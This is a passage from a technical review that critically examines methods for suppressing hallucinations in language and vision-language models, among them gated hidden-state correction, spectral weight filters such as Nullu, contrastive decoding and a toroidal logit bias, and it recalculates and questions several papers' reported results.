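When the score is high enough, the program takes the eight most likely next tokens and calculates the hidden state each would lead to. It chooses the token with the highest value of log p − β × s, where p is the token's probability, s is the anomaly score of the resulting state, and β grows with the current anomaly score. Suppose β is 0.5, one token has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a score of 5, and another has a probability of 0.3 and leads to a score of 1. Their values are −3.0 and −1.7, so the program picks the less likely token. This method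 uses the hidden states only to guide the choice of token, whereas the other methods edit them.

#### Does the gate spare correct answers?

Nielsen and colleagues tested their correction method and five others, including inference-time intervention, on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Without the gate, the methods damaged 54% to 64% of the answers that had been correct. With it, they damaged 21% to 23%. The gate also raised the six methods' average accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.43 to 0.69. The damage rates with the gate are so similar across the six methods that the gate clearly matters more than the choice of correction.

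PCNET's own correction method has a damage rate of 53.7% without the gate and a preservation rate of 79.3% with it. The abstract gives 53.7% as the damage rate with the gate, but the results table defines it as the rate without the gate.

A gate that preserves 79.3% of correct answers still spoils about one in five. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 50 hallucinations, it would spoil 197 correct answers. Even if the method corrected all 50 hallucinations, accuracy would fall from 95% to 80%. At this rate, a method that corrected every hallucination would raise accuracy only if more than about 17% of the original answers were wrong. Half the answers in Nielsen and colleagues' test were wrong by design, so the test makes intervening look far more worthwhile than it would be for a model that is usually right.

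This estimate is too pessimistic for two reasons. The detector's threshold suited a test with many errors, and a developer could raise it where errors are rare. The test also counted some acceptable answers as spoiled, such as when Mistral-7B replaced "CASTLE BAR" with a sentence saying that Castlebar is the county town of Mayo. In another example, however, the intervention changed the county given for a flag from Kent to Hampshire, which is a real error.

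#### Easy errors

The wrong answers in the test also seem unusually easy to detect and correct. In the paper's examples, the starting answer to a question about Henry VIII's second wife is "PARIS", and the starting answer to a question about what people with thalassophobia fear is "Jonathan Swift". These look like answers to other questions, not mistakes the models made. Such obvious mismatches may explain why PCNET's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three of the four question sets, but between 0.66 and 0.81 on TruthfulQA, where the false answers are plausible.

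If the starting answer is "PARIS", letting the model answer again would often count as a correction. The reported accuracy of 0.50 without intervention comes from the test's design, which makes half of the starting answers wrong, so it doesn't measure the models' accuracy or how much of the gain comes from answering again.

A second experiment suggests that PCNET's scores depend heavily on the set-up. When Nielsen and colleagues compared it with retrieval, PCNET averaged 0.29 on TriviaQA across Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. In the main results, it scored 0.60 and 0.81 on these models. Retrieval scored higher in the second experiment, at 0.47, presumably because the documents supplied facts that the models lacked.

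### From choosing an option to writing an answer

Many steering studies rely on multiple-choice scores, which are quick to compute. The table compares changes in these scores with changes in what the same model wrote.

| Method and model | TruthfulQA multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, LLaMA-7B | 25.7 → 25.9 | 31.6 → 49.1 true on TruthfulQA |
| Inference-time intervention, Llama-3-8B | 39.4 → 43.7 | 56.6 → 48.4 correct on TriviaQA |
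| Adaptive Activation Cancellation, LLaMA 3-8B | 29 → 33 | no exact matches on TruthfulQA before or after |
| Dynamic Contextual Orthogonalization, Llama-3-70B | 49.6 → 48.2 | 74.8 → 76.1 correct on TriviaQA |
| PCNET, Llama-3.2-1B | 23 → 36 | 50 → 50 true and informative on TruthfulQA |
| PCNET, Qwen3-4B | 33 → 51 | 50 → 78 true and informative on TruthfulQA |

Only the last row shows a clear improvement in both scores, and the baseline for its written score comes from PCNET's test set, in which half the answers are wrong. In the other rows, one score changes while the other stays the same or moves in the opposite direction. Two of the rows also compare different question sets, so their scores differ in subject as well as format.

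Multiple-choice and free-text results can diverge because a multiple-choice score compares the probabilities of sentences the model didn't write. Steering can make a true sentence more probable than the false ones listed, while the model is still more likely to write a different falsehood. Conversely, a model that learns to answer "I have no comment" becomes more truthful in free text, although its ranking of the listed options may hardly change.

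A multiple-choice gain is therefore poor evidence that a filter will help someone who asks a chatbot a question. The TriviaQA results are closer to that use because the models had to recall and write the answers themselves. On TriviaQA, one steering method lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score by eight points, and another raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by a little over one point.

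## Can a spectral filter on the weights suppress hallucination?

Spectral edits to the weights have made several small vision-language models from 2023 invent fewer objects when they describe photographs. How much the edits help is uncertain, partly because two research groups tested the same edit on the same model and got very different results.

### Deleting small singular values

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) describes an early edit of this kind, meant for text. The method, called layer-selective rank reduction, deletes the small singular values of single weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of components, one for each singular value, so an edit can drop the weak components and keep the strong ones, as in the two-by-two example at the start.

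To use the method, a developer searches for the combination of matrix type, layer and share of components to keep that helps most. The main test asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, to complete facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Editing a single layer raised its accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1%, while its perplexity on its training text rose from 4.8 to 5.0. Removing components from late feed-forward layers improved results, but doing so in early ones made them worse.

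Most of the newly correct answers concerned facts that were rare in the training data. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model had learned these facts weakly and that the small components kept it from recalling them. When they kept only the small components of a matrix, the model produced common words or a wrong answer of the right type.

The edit improved recall, but this is weak evidence that it reduced hallucination. On the questions that the edit fixed, GPT-J had mostly answered with words such as "the" or "of", which make no factual claim. Accuracy also doesn't show how the answers to the other questions changed. If the edit turned some of the remaining non-answers into the names of wrong languages, the model hallucinated more even though its accuracy rose.

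### Removing whole directions

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, searched the hidden states, instead of the weights, for directions to delete. Each photograph they used had an accurate description and a false one, in which GPT-3.5 had swapped in objects that a model might hallucinate. They ran a vision-language model on the photograph with each description. At each layer from 16 to 32, they averaged the hidden states over each description and subtracted the accurate description's average from the false one's. They stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix E and kept the k directions with the largest singular values.

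If V holds those directions as columns, the edited feed-forward weights are:

W′ = (I − VVᵀ) W

Here VVᵀ gives the part of a vector that lies along the k directions, and I leaves a vector unchanged. The edited network can no longer add anything to the hidden state along those directions, but attention still can, and anything earlier layers added there remains.

With k set to 4, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an invented object fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. About one percentage point of this drop came from beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences and keeps the most probable. In a separate test with longer captions, the captions mentioned 63.6% of a sample of real objects, compared with 64.1% before the edit, so they did not simply leave more out.

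The drawback was greater for MiniGPT-4, which tends to answer "yes" when asked whether an object is in a picture. On the easiest POPE questions, the edit raised its accuracy from 64% to 77%. The model rejected about 76% of absent objects, up from 32%, but it recognised only 79% of those present, down from 97%.

Yang and colleagues also identified the words most strongly associated with the deleted directions. These included "another", "nearby", "left", "right" and "background", and they overlapped with words LLaVA-1.5 often uses when its input image is distorted. The researchers infer that the edit weakens tendencies that come from the language model. This seems plausible, since a model that makes little use of the image may well add details such as another chair in the background. But the words could instead reflect how GPT-3.5 rewrote the captions.

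The result depended heavily on k, the number of directions deleted. Deleting two directions left the rate at 20.2%, deleting four gave 15.2%, and deleting eight gave 17.8%. If hallucination lay mainly along the leading directions, deleting the first two should have lowered the rate more than it did. The result for four directions is identical to the main result, so Yang and colleagues seem to have chosen k on the same test they report.

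### Weakening directions instead of deleting them

Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025), in *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, use the same kind of caption pairs but only weaken the directions they find. Their method has five steps at each layer from 16 to 32:

1. For photograph i, average the hidden states over the false caption to get x_i⁺ and over the true caption to get x_i⁻. The difference is d_i = x_i⁺ − x_i⁻.
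2. Combine the N differences into one matrix, C = (1/N) Σ d_i d_iᵀ. Its entry in row a and column b is the average product of the a-th and b-th numbers of the differences.
3. Find the eigenvectors q_j of C and their eigenvalues λ_j, largest first. Each eigenvalue is the average squared gap between false and true captions along its eigenvector.
4. Build the filter P = Σ q_j q_jᵀ / (1 + αλ_j). It splits a vector into its parts along the eigenvectors, multiplies each part by 1/(1 + αλ_j), and adds the parts together again.
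5. Replace the output matrix W of the feed-forward network with W′ = PW.

Ali and colleagues call C a covariance matrix, but they don't subtract the average difference before computing it. A shift shared by all the pairs therefore produces a large eigenvalue.

To illustrate the filter with the four hidden states in the table at the start, we can pair the hallucinated state (1, 2) with the correct state (2, 1), and (−2, −1) with (−1, −2). Both differences are (−1, 1), so C has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2 along (−1, 1) and 0 along (1, 1). If α is 4.5, the filter multiplies any vector's component along (−1, 1) by 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and leaves the component along (1, 1) unchanged.

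A feed-forward output of (1, 2) then becomes (1.45, 1.55), and an output of (2, 1) becomes (1.55, 1.45). The filter nearly erases the difference between the hallucinated output and the correct one, rather than turning the first into the second. Weakening a direction makes a false state true only if true states lie close to zero along that direction. Yang and colleagues assume this in their derivation, where a false caption's state is a true one plus a hallucinated part and noise. Steering doesn't need this assumption because it adds a fixed vector, which can move a state past zero to the other side.

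### How much each direction keeps

Ali and colleagues set α from the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. If the leading direction is to keep a fraction η of its length, then 1/(1 + αλ₁) = η, which gives:

α = (1 − η) / (ηλ₁)

The paper sets η = 0.1, so αλ₁ is 9 and the leading direction keeps 10% of its length. A direction with a tenth of the leading eigenvalue has αλ = 0.9 and keeps 1/1.9, or 53%, of its length. One with a hundredth keeps 92%. Variance depends on squared length, so the leading direction keeps only 1% of its variance, not the 10% implied by the paper's description of η as the share of variance that remains.

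The table applies both methods to an invented spectrum. The last column uses a value of α about 12 times smaller.

| Eigenvalue, relative to the largest | Kept by Nullu (k = 4) | Kept by the soft filter (αλ₁ = 9) | Kept with the smaller α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 0% | 27% | 81% |
| 10% | 0% | 53% | 93% |
| 5% | 0% | 69% | 96% |
| 4% | 100% | 74% | 97% |
| 1% | 100% | 92% | 99% |

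Nullu deletes the fourth direction and keeps the fifth, although their eigenvalues are almost equal. The soft filter avoids this abrupt cut-off, but it slightly weakens many directions that Nullu would leave unchanged.

The real spectra are steep, with a few large eigenvalues and a long tail. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that hallucination has a structure of its own, since pure noise would give a flat spectrum. But hidden states usually vary much more along some directions than others, whatever the text. A better comparison would have been the differences between two true captions of the same photograph, which might also have a steep spectrum.

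### Results on three models

The table shows scores without and with the filter. The first three rows are percentages, and the last is a mark out of 10 from GPT-4.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object | 19.5 → 15.5 | 28.1 → 17.8 | 20.6 → 15.4 |
| Invented share of the objects mentioned | 6.3 → 5.4 | 11.2 → 8.8 | 6.7 → 5.3 |
| Accuracy on the hardest POPE questions | 74.0 → 75.5 | 50.1 → 52.1 | 66.7 → 73.8 |
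| Detail on LLaVA-Bench | not given | 3.6 → 4.8 | 4.2 → 4.7 |

The caption results come from 500 photographs and three runs, and the improvements in the first row exceed the variation between runs. For LLaVA-1.5, the gain is about 20 captions in 500.

On POPE, mPLUG-Owl2 improved most. Its published scores imply that, on the hardest questions, it answered "no" for about 60% of absent objects, up from 41%, and recognised 88% of those present, down from 92%. MiniGPT-4 barely changed and still answered "yes" for about 93% of absent objects.

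The abstract says the filter does not degrade caption quality, but the caption results include no measure of quality, and the first two rows of the table suggest some loss. In all three models, the share of faulty captions fell by a larger proportion than the share of named objects that were invented. If faulty captions still contained as many invented objects on average, the filtered models named roughly 5% to 17% fewer real ones. This estimate is rough, and the higher marks for detail are evidence against a loss. But those marks come from LLaVA-Bench, which has only 24 pictures, and four papers on this kind of edit report marks for detail from 3.6 to 5.6 for the unedited MiniGPT-4.

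*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) shows how misleading a caption score can be when researchers report it alone. The paper's method changes the model's attention to the picture during generation. Raising the method's strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 25% to 1%, but the F1 score for objects, which also falls when captions omit real ones, dropped from 76 to 49.

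Ali and colleagues' examples suggest that the filter can remove some hallucinations, but that filtered models still make mistakes. Shown cut-open purple fruit, LLaVA-1.5 described apples, oranges, bananas and grapes. With the filter, it mentioned none of these and said the fruit resembled figs or dates. The filtered mPLUG-Owl2 recognised the fruit as mangosteens, but wrongly added that they are "also known as mangos".

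### Two strengths for one rule

Ali and colleagues used α = 70 for the captions and LLaVA-Bench, but α = 6 for POPE and for A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require reasoning about a picture. Their rule can't produce both values for the same model, because λ₁ depends on the model's hidden states and not on the test. If the rule gives 70 for LLaVA-1.5, the leading direction keeps 56% of its length at α = 6 (last column of the table of kept shares). If the rule gives 6, the leading direction keeps less than 1% at α = 70. Yet the paper states that every experiment used η = 0.1 and that test scores played no part in choosing α.

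This matters more for an edit to the weights than for a setting that a program can change with each question. The caption scores and the POPE scores come from two differently edited models, and someone who installs the filter has to pick one. In a test on 100 photographs, captions improved over a wide range of α, so the method may not need precise tuning. But the published scores don't show how well a single edited model does on all the benchmarks.

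Ali and colleagues also stopped the captions at 64 tokens, or about 50 words, as Yang and colleagues had done in their main test. Models tend to mention the obvious objects first, and Yang and colleagues found that longer captions contain more hallucinations, though Nullu still did better than the unedited model at greater lengths. Lu, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Imbalance*, found invented objects in 48% of LLaVA-1.5's captions, and *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* reported 53%. Longer captions presumably explain these higher rates. The soft filter's caption test therefore covers the part of a description where errors are least common.

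The results for different layers are odd. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on A-OKVQA.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.49% |
| 8–16 | 72.84% |
| 8–24 | 72.66% |
| 16–24 | 72.58% |
| 24–32 | 72.49% |
| 16–32 | 75.46% |

Filtering the first half of the chosen layers gained 0.09 points and filtering the second half gained nothing, but filtering both gained almost 3 points. Perhaps either half can produce the error alone, so a filter has to cover both. Nullu's caption results don't follow this pattern, since editing only layers 24 to 32 achieved most of the improvement (16.2%, against 15.2% for the full range). The A-OKVQA figures have no error ranges, and I would want to see the jump repeated before basing an explanation on it.

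### Is soft removal better than hard removal?

The soft filter scored 75.46% on A-OKVQA, and Nullu scored 75.02%. In a test of 1,000 questions, that difference would be four or five answers, which could easily be due to chance.

Ali and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the eigenvectors of C with the singular vectors of the difference matrix E. It scored 75.28%, and they attribute its slightly lower score to structure that the covariance contains and the singular vectors lack. No such structure exists. If E = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values, then:

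C = EᵀE / N = V (S²/N) Vᵀ

The eigenvectors of C are therefore the singular vectors in V, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values divided by N. The two versions damp the same directions and can differ only in how strongly they damp each one. If one singular value is three times another, the corresponding eigenvalues differ by a factor of nine, so the covariance version damps the weaker direction less.

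The same identity applies to Nullu. Given the same captions and layers, Nullu deletes the directions that the soft filter damps most, so comparing the two methods tests only the effect of damping directions instead of deleting them. The soft filter seems far better on captions, but this depends on which group's measurement of Nullu is correct. The table shows the percentage of captions with an invented object, without and with Nullu. Both groups used beam search for the first two models but not for the third.

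| Nullu as measured by | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 19.5 → 15.2 | 30.1 → 21.4 | 22.9 → 15.6 |
| Ali and colleagues | 18.3 → 18.8 | 25.3 → 22.7 | 20.6 → 16.4 |

Ali and colleagues say they tried several configurations of Nullu and reported the best, but its benefit still disappeared on LLaVA-1.5 and shrank on MiniGPT-4. In Yang and colleagues' results, hard removal works about as well as soft removal on LLaVA-1.5. No follow-up study has yet rerun the soft filter in the same way.

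### The 2026 successors

Both methods weaken a direction without measuring how much true descriptions depend on it. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) instead derives its edit to the deeper feed-forward weights from the Wiener filter, a standard signal-processing tool. A Wiener filter keeps a fraction s/(s + n) of each direction, where s is the variance of the wanted signal and n is the variance of the noise. The soft filter's factor has the same form, because 1/(1 + αλ) equals (1/α)/(1/α + λ). In effect, it treats λ as the noise variance and 1/α as the signal variance in every direction. Measuring the signal separately could spare the directions that true captions use heavily.

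Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, try to protect ordinary meaning in two other ways. They first remove the part of the false captions' hidden states that the main components of the true captions can explain. They then edit only the weight vectors that align most closely with the remainder. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of faulty captions fell from 20.4% to 12.8%. BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with reference captions, fell from 15.72 to 15.31, though it rose on the other two models.

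One of their tables probably contains a copying error. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading questions, it lists identical scores for the edited mPLUG-Owl2 and the edited MiniGPT-4 in every column. If those scores are correct, the edit lowered mPLUG-Owl2's overall accuracy from 47.3% to 37.3%, although the text reports consistent improvement.

Nullu's gains on POPE also vary widely between tests, which adds to the doubts about it. On the easiest questions, Nullu raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy by 12.9 points in Yang and colleagues' test, 4.2 in Ali and colleagues' and 0.7 in Zhu and colleagues'.

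Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, changed the pictures instead of the captions. They took 5,000 photographs, had GPT-3.5 add false objects to the captions, and used an image generator to redraw each photograph five times to match its false caption. They then gave the vision-language model the original caption with the original picture and with the redrawn ones. As in Nullu, the leading singular vectors of the differences define a subspace to delete, but this method deletes it from the hidden states during generation and does not change the weights.

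This reduced LLaVA-1.5's rate of faulty captions to 13.1%, with BLEU almost unchanged. When Dastmalchi and colleagues altered the captions instead, the rate was 15.2%, and altering both gave 15.7%. They conclude that altering pictures gives clearer hallucination directions, because a probe could also tell altered pictures from originals more reliably than it could tell altered captions from originals. But a redrawn picture may contain traces of the image generator that are unrelated to its content. Redrawing photographs to match their true captions would show how much of the signal comes from such traces. The number of deleted directions again differed by model (8, 64 and 32), and they chose it by searching.

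Lu and colleagues use "spectral" in another sense, to refer to spatial frequencies. Their method, FLASH, treats a head's attention to the parts of a picture as a small image and splits it into these frequencies, where high frequencies are abrupt changes between neighbouring parts. In selected heads, it reduces the high frequencies in the attention scores, so that attention spreads over more of the picture. It also boosts the high frequencies in the information that the heads pass on, to preserve fine detail. FLASH does this while the model writes, without changing the weights.

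The table compares the methods on LLaVA-1.5. The first four rows use 64-token captions. Rows with a baseline of 20.4 repeat figures first published with Nullu, so they are not independent measurements of the unedited model.

| Method | What it changes | Captions with an invented object | Effect on wording or content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullu | Feed-forward weights | 20.4% → 15.2% | BLEU 15.72 → 15.69 |
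| Soft spectral filter | Feed-forward weights | 19.5% → 15.5% | none reported with the captions |
| Selective projection (Zhu and colleagues) | Some of the weights | 20.4% → 12.8% | BLEU 15.72 → 15.31 |
| Altered pictures (Dastmalchi and colleagues) | Hidden states | 20.4% → 13.1% | BLEU 15.72 → 15.82 |
| FLASH (Lu and colleagues) | Attention | 48.1% → 47.5% | 51% of objects covered before and after, on AMBER |

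FLASH hardly changed the caption score, and on another model, Shikra, the score got slightly worse (49.2% to 49.6%). It did better on AMBER, a second test of descriptions, where the share containing a hallucination fell from 30.5% to 25.0%. The share of a picture's objects that the descriptions covered stayed at 51%. This is better evidence than BLEU that the improvement was harmless, since a caption can match the reference's phrasing and still omit half the picture. With FLASH, answers to POPE questions took 1.69 times as long.

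### Facts without a picture, and larger models

The studies of Nullu, the soft filter and the three successors in the table all tested vision-language models from 2023, the largest with 13 billion weights, so they don't show that such a filter helps a current large model. Liu, Zhong and colleagues removed the direction between the average hallucinated state and the average correct state in three more recent vision-language models, and hallucination did not fall. But they removed only one direction, and Nullu also failed to reduce hallucination when it removed only two, so removing more directions might still help.

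These results also do not establish an effect on facts recalled from memory. When a model describes a photograph, the correct information is in its input, and the error often comes from a learned association, such as between tables and chairs. Weakening that association gives the photograph more influence on the description. A question about an obscure person's birthday does not contain the answer, so the model has nothing in its input to rely on instead.

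Of the results here, rank reduction in GPT-J comes closest to a success with text. It suggests that editing a model's weights can bring out facts the model has learned weakly, but the accuracy score doesn't show whether the edit also suppressed false claims.

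## Can reshaping next-word probabilities suppress hallucination?

Adjusting the logits (the scores a model gives each possible next token) can make answers somewhat more accurate. But when researchers tested the parts of these methods separately, much of the gain came from a rule that excludes unlikely tokens. A purely geometric version, the toroidal logit bias, showed no benefit when its developer repeated the test.

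### Subtracting a worse prediction

Contrastive decoding compares two sets of logits for the same next token. One comes from the model as normal. The other comes from a source that should hallucinate more, such as a smaller model, an earlier layer, or the same model with a blurred image. The program then pushes the normal logits away from the worse ones:

z_new = z + α (z − z_worse)

Here z is a token's normal logit, z_worse is its logit from the worse source, and α sets the strength.

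*Mitigating Manifold Departure* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with the example of a blue banana. Text about bananas leads a model to give "yellow" a high probability, and a blurred picture does little to lower it. The table applies the formula to three possible next words, with invented logits and α = 1.

| Next word | Logit, clear image | Logit, blurred image | New logit | Probability before | Probability after | After, with a cut-off |
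|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 54% | 15% | 25% |
| blue | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 44% | 45% | 75% |
| piano | −1.0 | −5.0 | 3.0 | 3% | 40% | 0% |

The subtraction puts "blue" ahead of "yellow", because only the clear image supports "blue". But it also makes "piano" a serious candidate, because blurring lowered the logit of "piano" even more than that of "blue". Most methods therefore add a cut-off that discards any token whose original probability is less than a fraction β of the highest one. With the usual β of 0.1, the cut-off here is 5.4%, which removes "piano".

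### Contrasting layers: DoLa and DeLTa

DoLa, published by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues in 2024, uses an earlier layer of the same model as the worse source of next-word probabilities. It relies on the observation that correct tokens tend to gain probability in the later layers.

*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to several layers. It fits a straight line to each token's logits over the last few layers, then takes the line's value at a chosen point, which can lie beyond the last layer. Suppose a 32-layer model has to name the capital of Washington state. In layers 30 to 32, "Seattle" has logits of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, and "Olympia" has 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0. Seattle is ahead at the last layer, but at a hypothetical layer 33 the lines give 5.3 for Seattle and 6.0 for Olympia, the correct answer.

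The table shows scores in percent for ordinary sampling, the cut-off alone, and DeLTa, which includes the cut-off.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 39.1 / 44.1 / 44.1 | 51.3 / 54.5 / 54.1 | 50.0 / 53.8 / 53.8 |
| Natural Questions | 11.5 / 13.0 / 13.0 | 16.0 / 18.2 / 17.9 | 14.0 / 16.4 / 16.4 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 64.1 / 60.7 / 65.4 | 53.8 / 40.9 / 47.0 | 44.0 / 46.9 / 48.9 |
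| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no questions) | 76.9 / 78.1 / 81.2 | 65.3 / 69.7 / 72.5 | 64.0 / 66.0 / 72.1 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 78.7 / 81.6 / 81.6 | 31.0 / 35.8 / 38.2 | 42.8 / 47.8 / 50.1 |

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test factual recall, fitting lines added nothing to the cut-off. He and colleagues tuned the method for each model and question set, and for Qwen and Llama on these two sets they settled on a line through the last two layers, read at the last layer. A line through two points passes through both, so it returns the last layer's own logits and could not have changed the scores, which are identical with and without it. They still credit DeLTa with extracting factual knowledge beyond what the cut-off provides.

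DeLTa did better at reasoning, beating the cut-off by 3 to 6 points on StrategyQA. On TruthfulQA it also beat the cut-off for all three models, but Mistral scored almost 7 points lower with DeLTa than with ordinary sampling. The gains over ordinary sampling are hard to interpret because He and colleagues penalised repeated words in all the other methods.

The same tests gave mixed results for DoLa. With a contrast layer from the lower half of the model, it raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 44.0% to 48.2% but lowered Mistral's from 53.8% to 42.9%. With a contrast layer from the upper half, the share of Qwen's answers that were true rose from 68.9% to 79.6%, but the share that were informative fell from 92.4% to 75.0%, and its TriviaQA accuracy fell by more than 5 points.

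### Contrasting images

Visual contrastive decoding, which Sicong Leng and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds noise to the image to obtain the worse logits. The noise is supposed to make the model rely more on learned associations between objects, so that subtracting these logits from those for the original image removes hallucinated objects from the output.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that LLaVA-1.5 mostly answered "no" when given a noisy image on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a picture. Subtracting the noisy-image logits therefore pushed the model towards "yes", whether or not the object was there. This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on the easiest COCO questions, where the model said "yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on a harder set where the model already said "yes" too often.

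Yin and colleagues then tried a sham method that used no second image and changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. It reached 89.6% on the easiest COCO questions, a point more than visual contrastive decoding.

The cut-off can also make a contrastive method look effective when the program samples its answers. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a phone that was not in the picture. Sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. A cut-off of 9.1% removes "yes", so the answer is always right. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gives the same result with no contrast or cut-off.

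In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues separated these effects in captions for 500 photographs. The table shows the percentage of captions with an invented object.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding, with cut-off | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
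| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Captions were worse with the contrast than with the cut-off alone. Replacing the contrast with random noise of similar size gave 51.4% on LLaVA-1.5, which was also better than the result with the real contrast.

Bendre and colleagues conclude that contrastive adjustments contain no signal about hallucination. Their evidence is strong for visual contrastive decoding, which on average raised the logits of invented objects more than those of real ones in all three models. But the conclusion goes too far for self-introspective decoding, which gets its worse logits by keeping only the parts of the image that seem least important. It raised the logits of invented objects less than those of real ones in all three models (0.27 against 0.85 in LLaVA-1.5). Bendre and colleagues object that it raised the logits of invented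 objects more often than it lowered them, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the relative gain matters. The signal was still too weak to be useful, because greedy decoding produced fewer faulty captions.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with its method clearly beating both regular decoding and visual contrastive decoding on POPE. However, it sampled the answers and used a cut-off of 0.1, so some of the gain over regular decoding may come from the cut-off.

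### Does subtraction push the model off course?

Zhuang and colleagues explain the harm differently. They argue that the expectations a model learns from text, such as that a banana is probably yellow, are usually helpful, but contrastive decoding weakens them even when the picture agrees. In their tests, visual contrastive decoding lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on all three versions of POPE by 1.3 to 2.0 points.

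Zhuang and colleagues also describe the damage geometrically, as "manifold departure". The logits are essentially a linear function of the final hidden state, so subtracting logits has much the same effect as moving that state away from the one the blurred image produces. They called a state abnormal if it was further from its nearest neighbours among states from normal use than 95% of normal states are. Visual contrastive decoding made 2,589 of 3,000 states abnormal at half strength and all 3,000 at full strength.

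Their own results cast doubt on whether departure causes the errors. Instruction contrastive decoding, which uses a misleading prompt to produce its worse logits, made 1,887 of the 3,000 states abnormal at full strength, yet it improved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on all three versions of POPE.

Their alternative is a spectral filter on the final hidden state. They ran the model on 50 prompts without an image and used singular value decomposition to find the five directions along which the hidden states varied most. During generation, the filter weakens the part of each state that lies along these directions:

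h′ = h − αγδ h_proj

Here h_proj is the projection of h onto the five directions, γ grows with the model's uncertainty about the next token, and δ is 1 minus the cosine between h and h_proj. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 47.4% to 26.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 33.6% to 26.8% on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The F1 score for objects, which also penalizes omitted objects, rose on LLaVA-1.5 and fell by 1.5 points on Qwen3-VL-8B.

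These are large improvements, but the theory doesn't explain them well. Zhuang and colleagues intend δ to detect a conflict between the picture and the model's expectations, but the cosine between a state and its projection only measures how much of the state's length lies in the subspace. If the subspace is the first axis, the state (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and a δ of 0.4, while (4, 3) has a δ of 0.2. The filter therefore removes a smaller fraction of the text-based part when that part dominates and seems most likely to override the picture.

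All these methods slow the model down, unlike Spectral Representation Filtering, which edits the weights once. Zhuang and colleagues measured 0.48 seconds per example for ordinary decoding, 1.05 for their filter and 2.14 for visual contrastive decoding, which has to process a second image. DeLTa took 1.4 times as long per token on Qwen, 3.6 times on Mistral and 5.1 times on Llama.

### The toroidal logit bias

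Contrastive methods at least get their adjustment from the model's own predictions. In *Topological Constraints for Coherent Language Models* (2026), Sylvain Cormier of Paraxiom Research proposes using a fixed geometric pattern instead. Cormier argues that models hallucinate because nothing stops their internal states from drifting, and that the right geometry would limit the drift.

The method in Cormier's *Topological Coherence* (2026) assigns each token a position on a grid whose opposite edges join, forming a torus, the surface of a ring. Cormier took the shape from the Tonnetz, a diagram of musical harmony. A bias adjusts the logits to favour tokens that lie close on the grid to the preceding text. The example settings use a 12 by 12 grid and a bias strength of 0.3. Distances wrap around the edges, so columns 1 and 11 are two steps apart.

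A token's position comes from modular arithmetic (the remainder after division), not from the token's meaning. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each of the 144 positions would hold about 1,000. "Paris" might share a position with a fragment of computer code and lie far from "France".

Cormier's argument for the torus concerns its spectral gap, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the grid's Laplacian (the matrix used earlier to study attention as a graph). For a grid with N positions along each side, it is:

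λ₁ = 2 − 2 cos(2π/N)

For a grid with side length N = 12, the spectral gap λ₁ is 0.27. If we spread values over the grid and let them diffuse between neighbours, any uneven pattern fades at least as fast as e^(−λ₁t), so at most 7% of it remains after ten units of time. Cormier regards the fast-fading patterns as noise and expects that removing them will reduce drift, and therefore hallucination. Doubling N to 24 would cut the gap to 0.07.

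The formula is correct, but it describes the grid, not the tokens on it. Shuffling the tokens among the positions would leave the gap unchanged, so the gap contains no information about which next word is true. Cormier concedes that stability doesn't guarantee correctness and that a surviving pattern "may be stably wrong". A model that gives the same wrong birthday every time is stable in this sense.

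### The gain that disappeared

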